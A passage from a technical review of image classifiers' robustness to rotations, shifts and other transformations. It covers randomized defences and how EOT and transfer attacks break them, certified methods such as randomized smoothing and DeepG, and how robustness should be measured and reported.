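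In the model, each "image" is a single number x. Its class y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and x is normally distributed around y with a variance of 1. The attacker may change x by up to ε = 0.5. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x. Before classification, the defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and, in this example, a variance of 1, which shifts the data and makes the classes overlap more.

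Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The undefended classifier labels Φ(1) = 84.1% of points correctly, and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% are still labelled correctly after the attack. That is 69.1/84.1 = 82.2% of the points it originally labelled correctly.

With the defence, the two classes centre on 2 and 0, each with a variance of 2. The classifier correctly labels Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of the first class and 50% of the second, or 71.1% overall. The attack lowers these to 85.6% and 36.2%, or 60.9% overall. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1. Voting, which takes the most common answer over many random draws, then cancels the noise and restores the original classifier.

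| Classifier | Right before attack (%) | Right after attack (%) | Correct points that survive (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Added, then retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Retrained, with full voting | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Counted over all points, adding noise lowers accuracy both with and without an attack, and retraining and voting only recover the lost accuracy. The defence looks worst in the second-to-last column and best in the last, but the apparent gain arises because the last column excludes from its denominator the points already misclassified because of the noise.

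Real networks behaved similarly when Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images. Training on transformed images raised the network's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. This trade-off may be another reason random brightness protected so poorly in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, who had trained their networks on brightness changes of the same size.

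The proof covers only the simple model. It does not rule out a network that gives consistent answers on ordinary images and inconsistent ones on attacked images. Such a network would lose no clean accuracy, and Gao and colleagues suggest it as an aim for future defences.

### Voting against an attacker who rotates

Voting helps when the attacker rotates and shifts the image instead of adding a pixel-bounded perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly transformed copies of each image and returned the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this gave 81.5% accuracy under the grid attack on CIFAR-10, compared with about 70% for worst-of-10 training alone.

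The likely reason is that most of the remaining failures occur at a few isolated settings. If a network misclassifies a picture rotated by 17 degrees but not by 14 or 21, a further random rotation usually moves the picture away from that angle, so most of the randomly rotated copies get the right label. An attacker who can choose only an angle and two shifts cannot make all the neighbouring settings fail too, but one who changes pixels can search for a pattern that causes errors on most of the copies at once.

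### The same averaging in transfer attacks

Attackers also use random transformations when they have no access to the target network. A perturbation made on a substitute network often depends on that network's peculiarities. Averaging gradients over transformed copies of the image favours perturbations that still work when details change, which are more likely to work on another network. The calculation is the same as in EOT, but here the transformations stand in for differences between networks.

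*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares several such attacks. The Diverse Input Method resizes and pads the image at random, much as Xie's defence does. The Translation-Invariant Method approximates the average gradient over shifted copies of the image by computing a single gradient and applying a Gaussian blur to it. This works because a network responds to a shifted image in roughly the same way as to the original, so the gradient for each copy is roughly a shifted version of the original gradient, and averaging many shifted versions amounts to blurring one.

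Their own method blurs the image and then drops every second row, every second column or both. Doing this at two levels gives six smaller copies, which the attack enlarges to full size and uses along with the original. With perturbations made on Inception-v3 at ε = 16/255, the average success rate against seven defended systems was 13.0% for attacks using random resizing, 17.0% for those using shifts and 32.8% for those using the blurred copies. Combining the blurred copies with random resizing raised it to 46.0%. One of the seven systems used random resizing and padding as its defence, and the combined attack succeeded against it 38.2% of the time without querying it. The perturbation limit is twice the usual 8/255, so these rates would be lower in a standard test.

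### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The 2024 defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" revived several of the older ideas. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it feeds the network a stack of copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, then combines predictions from several layers by a rule called CrossMax. This rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then each class's highest resulting score from that class's scores. For each class it returns the third-highest result across the layers, so that one or two fooled layers cannot decide the outcome.

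The defence looked credible. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 61.8%, which is high but plausible. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" also produced cat-like features, as it does with networks that really are robust.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image. The surface was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they fixed the random draws. They then added known techniques one at a time. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images classified correctly at ε = 8/255.

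| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Made on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from building the attack images with an average in place of CrossMax, then using them against the real defence. CrossMax picks single scores from a sorted list, so its gradient can depend on very few layers at a time and change abruptly, whereas every layer contributes to the gradient of an average. EOT added only 3 to 5 points to the drop, perhaps because hundreds of PGD steps had already averaged out much of the randomness.

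The first version of this evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the pixel limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence. The defence still keeps little of its claimed robustness under the corrected attack.

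### Defences that make gradients disagree

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) observe in *DRIFT* that EOT works because gradients through different random transformations tend to agree. DRIFT places small trainable filters in front of an existing network, which is left unchanged, and chooses among them at random. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training rewards correct answers through every filter but penalises filters whose gradients point in similar directions, as measured by the squared cosine between them. This is close to what Gao and colleagues recommended, because the filters should lead to the same predictions on clean images but give an attacker different gradient directions.

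The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures classified correctly at ε = 4/255, for an attacker who knows about the defence.

| Network | No attack | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD with EOT and BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 60.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 53.7 |
| DeiT-S | 82.4 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 57.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 64.2 |

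The penalty on similar gradients clearly makes this attack harder. Without it, ResNet-v2 scored 75.7% against an attacker unaware of the filters and only 3.7% against an informed one. But gradients that disagree between draws also have high variance, so the accuracy reported with the penalty may only reflect an attack that stopped too early. The attack took 40 steps, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 against their own defence. The AutoAttack results are also weak evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack left that defence at 85.5% when its real accuracy under attack was at most 6.3%. The BPDA column is no stricter test, since the filters already have exact gradients and an approximation can only make them worse.

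DRIFT's theorem limits how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others, but it doesn't cover an attacker who targets all the filters together. With only four filters, the attacker can compute all four gradients instead of sampling filters at random. If the gradients are equally long and at right angles, a small step along their average raises the loss through each filter by half (1/√4) as much as a step of the same size made for that filter alone. By this rough estimate, an attack at 4/255 would do about as much damage as one at 2/255 against a single filter. This is some protection, but ordinary networks usually fail at 2/255 too.

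Guesmi and Shafique checked for obfuscated gradients. The computed gradients matched the measured slope of the loss, and the loss surface was smooth along two random directions. These checks rule out broken gradients, but testing random directions reveals little about the rare harmful ones. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found severe gradient masking even in fully differentiable networks with a convolutional front end and a skip connection. DRIFT's filters have a similar structure, though that alone doesn't show that they mask gradients. A more convincing test would combine the exact average over all four filters with the low-variance loss and at least 1,000 steps.

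Guesmi and Shafique also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It kept 36.4% accuracy on ResNet-v2 under PGD with EOT, but they could not run the full attack with BPDA because it needed too much memory, so DiffPure's robustness to the full attack is unknown. Athalye and colleagues had already objected to counting the attacker's computing time as protection, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

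The main evaluation of SmoothShift, the 2026 defence by Chen and colleagues, assumes that the attacker doesn't know the system will transform the image. Under that assumption, Xie's defence kept about 97% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% against EOT, which accounts for the transformations. SmoothShift's separate tests against informed attackers are therefore much better evidence of its strength.

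### Attackers who can only send queries

Random transformations have a more modest use against an attacker who cannot see inside the network and can make only a limited number of queries. The attacker changes the image slightly, checks whether the score of the correct label falls, and keeps the changes that lower it. Random transformations make the scores vary, so each comparison is unreliable. Gao and colleagues accept that the transformations help against this kind of attack, but warn that the attacker may work out which ones the system uses and average over them on a substitute network.

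*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) randomises the network's output instead of the image. It multiplies all of the raw scores by the same random factor before converting them to probabilities. If the two leading raw scores are 2 and 1 and the others are negligible, the top label gets 73% with a factor of 1, 88% with a factor of 2 and 62% with a factor of 0.5. An attacker who sees the probability fall from 88% to 62% cannot tell whether the last change to the image had any effect. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy on clean images stays the same, whereas random noise on the input usually lowers it slightly.

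Dashtbani and colleagues report that this scaling improves robustness to Square Attack, a strong query-based method, by up to 80%. They also found that it made the attack significantly harder for attackers who average repeated queries. It does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label, because the scaling never changes that label.

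## Guarantees over a range of transformations

A certificate rules out failure at every angle in a stated range, whereas a search can miss a harmful rotation between the settings it tried. Two kinds of method produce certificates. Randomized smoothing classifies many random versions of the image and returns the most common label, and its certificates hold at a chosen confidence, such as 99%. Deterministic methods calculate limits on every pixel over a range of angles, then bound the network's possible outputs for any image within those limits.

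### A vote over random angles

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to an image's pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the setting of a transformation instead, such as the angle of a rotation. For one image, the method has four steps:

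1. Rotate some copies of the image by random angles from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, classify them and note the most common label.
2. Draw a fresh set of random angles and count how many copies get that label.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower limit on the label's true probability at the chosen confidence.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify every rotation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

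Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is about 1.28 for p = 0.9, so with σ = 10 degrees the certificate covers rotations of up to 12.8 degrees in either direction.

To see why, suppose an attacker has rotated the image, so that the random angles centre on the attacker's angle instead of zero. In the worst case, the 10% of draws that are misclassified without an attack are all rotations of more than 12.8 degrees in the attacker's direction. If the attacker rotates the image by 5 degrees, the share of such draws rises to 22%. It reaches 50%, where the result of the vote could change, only at 12.8 degrees. No other arrangement of the errors lets a smaller rotation change the result.

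The number of votes limits the radius. At 99% confidence, it takes about 922 matching votes out of 1,000 to establish that p is at least 0.9. If σ is 10 degrees, even a unanimous vote certifies only 20 degrees with 200 copies and 26 degrees with 1,000. A larger σ increases the radius but also produces more extreme copies, which the network misclassifies more often. The certificate covers only the voting system, so anyone who relies on it must run the vote on every image.

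### Changes that add up exactly

The argument assumes that the attacker's change and the random one combine into a single change whose size is the sum of the two. This holds exactly for brightness, since adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. It also holds for Gaussian blurs if size is measured by squared width. Whole-pixel shifts add if the program fills the gaps with a mirror image, but not if it fills them with black. In that case, there are few enough shifts to test every one.

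Li and colleagues call their framework transformation-specific smoothing because it matches the noise to the transformation. A blur can't have a negative squared width, so they draw it from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If that distribution has mean m, the radius is

m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) )

For p = 0.9 this is 1.61m, compared with 1.28m for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. If the mean m is 10, p must be about 0.986 to certify every blur up to 6 pixels wide (a squared width of 36).

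Contrast and brightness together are harder. In the formula e^k · (x + b), a change with settings k and b followed by another with k′ and b′ gives

e^(k + k′) · (x + b + e^(−k) · b′)

The attacker's contrast setting k therefore rescales the random brightness b′, and Li and colleagues correct the probabilities for this. Their certificates apply to the formula without clipping, but an ordinary image file clips values above 1.

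### Why rotation needs a further bound

Rotating a pixel image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and cuts off the corners. A system that receives a rotated image and rotates it again for the vote therefore classifies slightly different images from those in the proof.

Fischer and colleagues handle this by computing a limit E on the ℓ2 distance between the twice-rotated image and the once-rotated one. They then replace the network with one that votes over copies of the image with random pixel noise, and whose prediction provably stays the same under any pixel change smaller than E. This inner vote lets the outer vote over angles work as if rotations added up exactly. They also black out the corners and blur the image slightly to keep E small. On CIFAR-10, using 200 angles with 15,000 noisy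 copies each required three million network evaluations and took 351 seconds per image.

A defender usually sees only the attacked image. A certified region around that image contains the original if the attack perturbed pixels, but may not if the attack rotated the image, because rotating it back doesn't restore the lost detail. For the strictest guarantee, Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values that each pixel of the original could have had. They tested this on MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees by a worst-of-100 attack. The system classified 82% of them correctly, and for 81% it could certify that the original would get the same label.

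A weaker guarantee takes E from the training images and should hold for at least 99% of new ones. For rotations up to 30 degrees, its certified accuracy (the share of test images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies) was 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10, 50% on a ten-category version of ImageNet and 6% on the full ImageNet. The two ImageNet figures cover only attackers who pick rotations at random, because computing a true maximum for E on large images was too slow. All four figures are corrected, because the version published in 2020 had a programming error, which members of Li's team pointed out.

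Without the limit E, the vote is a heuristic, but it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under worst-of-100 rotations from 26% to 85%. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a vote over artificial radar views without certifying the result.

### Certifying several hundred angles

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues avoid rotating twice. Their vote adds noise only to the pixels, and the certificate covers the range of angles as follows:

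1. Rotate the original image to several hundred evenly spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting).
2. At each angle, use the noise vote to certify a distance R within which no pixel change can alter the label.
3. Compute a limit M on how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest tested one.
4. If M is smaller than every R, certify the whole range.

To find M, the program checks about 200 finer steps in each gap and uses a limit on how fast the pixels can change to account for the values between those steps. This adds little computing time, because rotating an image is much faster than running up to 10,000 votes on it.

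The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images per dataset at 99.9% confidence, with the certified range in brackets.

| Change | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian blur, width | 90.6 (6 pixels) | 63.6 (4 pixels) | 51.6 (6 pixels) |
| Shift | 99.6 (8 pixels) | 80.8 (20 pixels) | 50.0 (100 pixels) |
| Brightness | 98.2 (±0.5) | 87.0 (±0.4) | 70.0 (±0.4) |
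| Brightness and contrast | 97.6 (±50%) | 82.4 (±40%) | 61.4 (±40%) |
| Rotation | 97.4 (±50°) | 63.6 (±30°) | 30.4 (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2 (±30%) | 58.8 (±30%) | 26.4 (±30%) |

Defences against rotation and scaling perform worst on the larger images, where the pixel noise greatly reduces accuracy. The ImageNet system for rotation had a clean accuracy of 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Halving the noise raised clean accuracy to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy from 30.4% to 9.8%. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the certified system scored 37.8% and the undefended network 37.0%, so on ImageNet the defence added a guarantee but hardly any measured robustness. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much larger, at about 69% against 21%.

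### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation have no simple rule for combining two settings into one. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a transformation in the form

H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) )

where F₁ encodes the setting θ, F₂ encodes the image x and H draws the result. Because the setting and the image meet only in a sum, part of the transformation behaves like an additive change. Extra random noise on the encoded image covers the rest, at the price of a smaller radius. If the imitation is never more than ε away from the real transformation, the certified radius R shrinks to no less than R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitating network. This correction is sound only if ε really is an upper limit, which is harder to prove for a neural network than for a formula.

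On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. Accuracy under PGD with EOT was 49.2% for pixelation and 25.5% for defocus blur, so the certified figures can't be far below the true worst-case accuracy. An undefended network scored 38.2% and 16.6% under the same attacks. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6%, five points less than Li and colleagues' method, which uses a bound specific to rotation.

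### Limits on every pixel

The simplest deterministic method, which needs no vote, gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value over a range of angles and passes these intervals through the network. The intervals don't capture that all pixels depend on the same angle, so the computed ranges can be too wide, and this error grows from layer to layer. Suppose that, over one degree, pixel a rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and pixel b from 0.1 to 0.3, and that a unit in the network computes 2a − 3b. Interval arithmetic pairs the lowest a with the highest b, and the highest a with the lowest b, which gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. If both pixels rise at a constant rate with the angle, the true range is only −0.1 to 0.1.

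DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps track of the angle by bounding each pixel between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. It computes the pixel's value at some sample angles and fits a line that lies as close below them as possible.
2. It computes a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
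3. It lowers the line enough to cover the angles between the samples.

If the pixel's value is 0.02 above the line at one angle, and the gap can shrink by at most 0.5 per degree, the value could be 0.03 below the line a tenth of a degree away, so the line must move down by 0.03. A verifier passes the lines through the network and certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. Splitting the range into smaller pieces makes the lines fit better. On MNIST with rotations up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% of images with pieces of 6 degrees and 98% with pieces of 1 degree.

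In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) went back to intervals for speed and changed how the network was trained. Their verifier, FGV, is fast enough to run during training, so the training can penalise the network's worst output over a small interval around a random angle. A network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 94.2% on all 10,000 MNIST test images, and verification took less than a thousandth of a second per image. They also trained a network to steer a car from camera images. With the camera tilted by up to 2 degrees, its certified steering error averaged 8 degrees, compared with 98 degrees for a network with ordinary training.

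FGV works poorly on networks without this training. On one CIFAR-10 network it certified only 23% of images, even when the rotation range was split into pieces of two millionths of a degree. Super-DeepG, the method of Cohen and colleagues, certified 65% of the same images. It finds essentially the same lines as DeepG, but replaces the step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) fits the pixels more closely by using several line segments. On MNIST with 6-degree pieces, this method certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but took 28 seconds per image. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.4 seconds.

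Cohen and colleagues report that Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than DeepG, but they ran DeepG on an older ordinary processor, where it took 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had used DeepG to certify the same share of images in 78 seconds each. Compared with that 78-second time, Super-DeepG is still 10 to 40 times faster.

### Cost, tightness and scale

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The networks and test images differ, so gaps of a few points mean little.

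| Method | Guarantee | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischer and colleagues | 99% confidence | 37 | 144 |
| Li and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 70.6 | usually under 200 |
| DeepG | certain | 65 | 78 |
| FGV with its own training | certain | 63.2 | 0.5 |
| Super-DeepG | certain | 65 | 1.9 |

For small images, the deterministic methods are now the better choice for rotation. They certify about as many images as the best smoothing method in a hundredth of the time, and the certified network then runs at normal speed. Smoothing is still better for large images and large networks, because it needs only the network's outputs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64-pixel images, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of 5 degrees. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% for rotations of 30 degrees on full ImageNet, but took up to 2,000 seconds per image.

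### Directions estimated from data

All of these methods certify a transformation specified in advance. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the likely changes from data. For each image, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset and measure how much these vary in each direction. They then use more noise for the vote in directions where the neighbours vary more.

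The certified region is an ellipsoid around the image. In a direction where the neighbours have standard deviation s, it extends a distance of s · σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is 1.9 in a direction where s = 3, but only 0.06 where s = 0.1.

On 100 photographs of faces, a network that detects smiles had a certified accuracy of 92% with this noise at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the same σ means different amounts of noise for the two methods and their certificates cover different regions. Five hundred neighbours span at most 499 directions, so the ellipsoid has no thickness in the many thousands of others, and almost any pixel perturbation falls outside it. The ellipsoid also does not correspond to "rotations up to 10 degrees", because a rotating image follows a curved path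 that soon leaves the flat space those directions span.

The proof also assumes that the noise keeps the shape estimated from the original image. A deployed system would receive only the altered image, so it would find different neighbours and use different noise, which the certificate doesn't cover. Niazi and colleagues say they aim for robustness to natural variation rather than to an adversary, and the guarantee makes more sense for that goal.

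### Certified but not secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change, but the label may be wrong. If an attacker has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, the system can certify the wrong answer. A classifier that gives every image the same label gets a certificate every time. They add that certificates can help attackers by revealing where no adversarial example exists, and that the only reliable warning is a missing certificate.

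This objection applies to a system in use, where nobody knows the correct label, but not to the accuracies in this section, which count only correctly classified test images. Fischer and colleagues' strictest guarantee partly addresses it by showing that the classifier gives an incoming image the same label as its unrotated original, but that label may be wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates for pixel perturbations are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Certificates for transformations can also fail to cover ordinary pixel perturbations. Li and colleagues certified 55.2% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations up to 30 degrees combined with a brightness change of up to 20% and a pixel change of up to 0.05 in ℓ2 distance. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, a common attack limit, can move an image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 35 times as far.

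## How robustness to transformations is measured

A network can correctly classify every unaltered test image and 85% of transformed ones, yet misclassify 75% of images when an attacker chooses the transformation. The hypothetical results below show how this can happen.

| Image | Unaltered | 30° left | 15° left | 15° right | 30° right | Shifted 3 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
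| Cat | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Ship | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Frog | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Truck | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Clean accuracy is 4 out of 4, or 100%. Average-case accuracy is 17 of the 20 transformed images, or 85%. Worst-case accuracy is 25%, because the classifier labels only the cat correctly under all five transformations. If all three errors had been on the truck, average-case accuracy would still be 85%, but worst-case accuracy would be 75%.

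Average-case accuracy estimates how the network will do when transformations happen by chance, as with a badly mounted camera, provided the test draws them about as often as they occur in use. More random draws make this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Worst-case accuracy measures how the network does when someone deliberately picks the transformation. Testing more transformations can lower this figure but never raise it, because an image counts as wrong once any transformation causes an error. A tester who tried only the two 30-degree turns would find the frog's error and report 75%. Any search therefore gives an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

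### What an evaluator has to report

A figure such as "60% under rotations and shifts" means little without the settings behind it:

- **Ranges.** A shift of 3 pixels is about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but little more than 1% of a 224-pixel photograph. Colour changes also need their formula.
- **Border filling and interpolation.** Changing the filling from black to mirrored cost one of Engstrom and colleagues' networks 19 points.
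- **The search.** A grid needs the number of values for each parameter. Worst-of-K needs K and the distribution of the draws.
- **The denominator.** If a network gets 80% of images right before an attack and 40% after it, some papers report 40% and others 50%, counting only the images it first got right.

Yang and colleagues checked whether their usual grid of 775 settings was fine enough by also testing 7,500 settings, with 75 angles and ten values for each of the two shifts. If the values are evenly spaced, the larger grid reduces the gap between neighbouring angles from 2 degrees to 0.8 and the gap between neighbouring shifts from 1.5 pixels to 0.7. The table gives grid accuracy in percent for networks with three kinds of worst-of-10 training.

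| Dataset and grid | Transformed images only | Transformed and unaltered images | Both, with consistency penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, 775 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| SVHN, 7,500 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 775 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 7,500 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 775 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 7,500 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 48.0 |

Testing nearly ten times as many settings lowered the measured accuracy by at most 2.5 points and left the ranking of the networks unchanged, so the coarse grid is good enough for comparing them. The network in the middle column lost the most accuracy on every dataset. This fits another of Yang and colleagues' observations, that the angles that fooled this network on CIFAR-10 were more scattered than those that fooled the other two. A coarse grid is more likely to miss scattered failures.

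The finer grid doesn't include every point in the coarse one. For example, ten evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels leave out zero, so an image could pass the fine grid and fail the coarse one. Counting an image as correct only if it passes both would give a tighter bound. The check is also weak evidence about large photographs, where Engstrom and colleagues' grid leaves much wider gaps between shifts.

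### Testing with a stronger search than the training used

A network learns to handle the transformations that its training search finds. Testing it with the same search therefore mostly measures how well it learned those, and can miss the failures that the search never reached. Yang and colleagues trained networks with a short gradient search over angles and shifts, then tested them with both a gradient search and the grid:

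| Dataset and training | Gradient test (%) | Grid test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, no penalty | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| SVHN, with penalty | 95.9 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 88.2 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 65.6 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 66.0 | 52.6 |

The gradient test overstates robustness and can also rank networks wrongly. On CIFAR-10, it ranks the network without the penalty first by about 2 points, but the grid puts that network 8 points behind. On CIFAR-100, it shows almost no difference between two networks that are 15 points apart. A network trained on the worst of ten draws also needs to be tested with a full grid or several hundred draws.

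### Testing on transformations that the training left out

A claim of robustness to rotations up to 30 degrees has to be tested on rotations in that range, whether or not the training included them. Testing whether the robustness carries over to other changes requires transformations unlike those in the training. Leaving the exact test transformation out of the training may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images that overlaid several shifted or otherwise distorted copies of a picture. These networks did much better on motion blur, although none had trained on it, because overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. Training on colour changes did not produce a similar gain.

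Mintun and colleagues measured how similar test corruptions are to the transformations used in training. They recorded how each transformation changed the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images, then took the distance between a test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled training transformations. Across 512 training schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of them, but brightness was an exception.

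They then built a new test set for ImageNet. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of CIFAR-10-C, while keeping the overall difficulty about the same for an ordinarily trained network. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.

| Training images | ImageNet-C (%) | Dissimilar corruptions (%) |
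| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 9 points to 1, while AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, which is good evidence that the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

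Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some kinds of transformation for a final test, just as researchers already hold back images. *BIRD* (2025) does this, training its robust networks on 15 kinds of corruption and testing them on four others. But two of the four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, resemble corruptions used in training, which include three kinds of noise and four of blur. Mintun and colleagues had warned that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main ones to serve as a final test.

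### Scoring a classifier that is itself random

A classifier that transforms its input at random may give the same image different labels on different tries, so a tester has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image on 60% of tries. Under average accuracy, the image counts as 0.4 of a correct answer. If a single error in ten tries counts as a failure, the classifier would fail almost every time. If all ten tries must be wrong, as Athalye and colleagues require, the attack would succeed only 0.6% of the time.

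Sitawarin and colleagues applied two of these rules to their random defence on Imagenette, using AutoAttack with EOT. When they classified the finished attack images ten times each and averaged the results, accuracy was 85.5%. When they counted an image as wrong after one error at any point in the attack, accuracy was 77.3%. AutoAttack stops attacking an image at its first error, which may be due to chance, and many such images were evidently classified correctly on later tries. Some errors under the stricter rule may not be caused by the attack, since a random classifier also sometimes mislabels unaltered images when it classifies them repeatedly. Clean accuracy should therefore be measured under the same rule and with the same number of tries.

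A robustness test should allow an attacker as many tries as the real system does. Average accuracy suits a system that allows one try, such as a marketplace that scans each upload once and suspends the account if it recognises a banned item. The one-error rule suits a filter that lets people resubmit a rejected picture, because the attacker needs to get through only once. An image that gets through on 5% of tries has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries.

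Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the best attack under the one-error rule would differ from one that maximises the average loss. In their experiment, though, changing the rule moved the score by only 8 points, while switching from AutoAttack to their own attack lowered it by 79.

### Whether the label survives

A test that allows rotations of up to 180 degrees will turn a 6 into a 9 and count the answer "9" as an error, although a person would also answer "9". The measured accuracy can then fall below the true worst-case accuracy, so it is an upper bound only if every transformation in the set preserves the label. The test would also count a network as correct for calling the upside-down digit a 6, even though that network is excessively invariant, meaning that it keeps its answer when the correct label has changed.

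In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this can happen even to a network with certified robustness. For each MNIST digit, they slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and changed the original's pixel values towards it by up to 0.4 each. Forty people then labelled these images and a set that one of the researchers had edited by hand. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 automatically generated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

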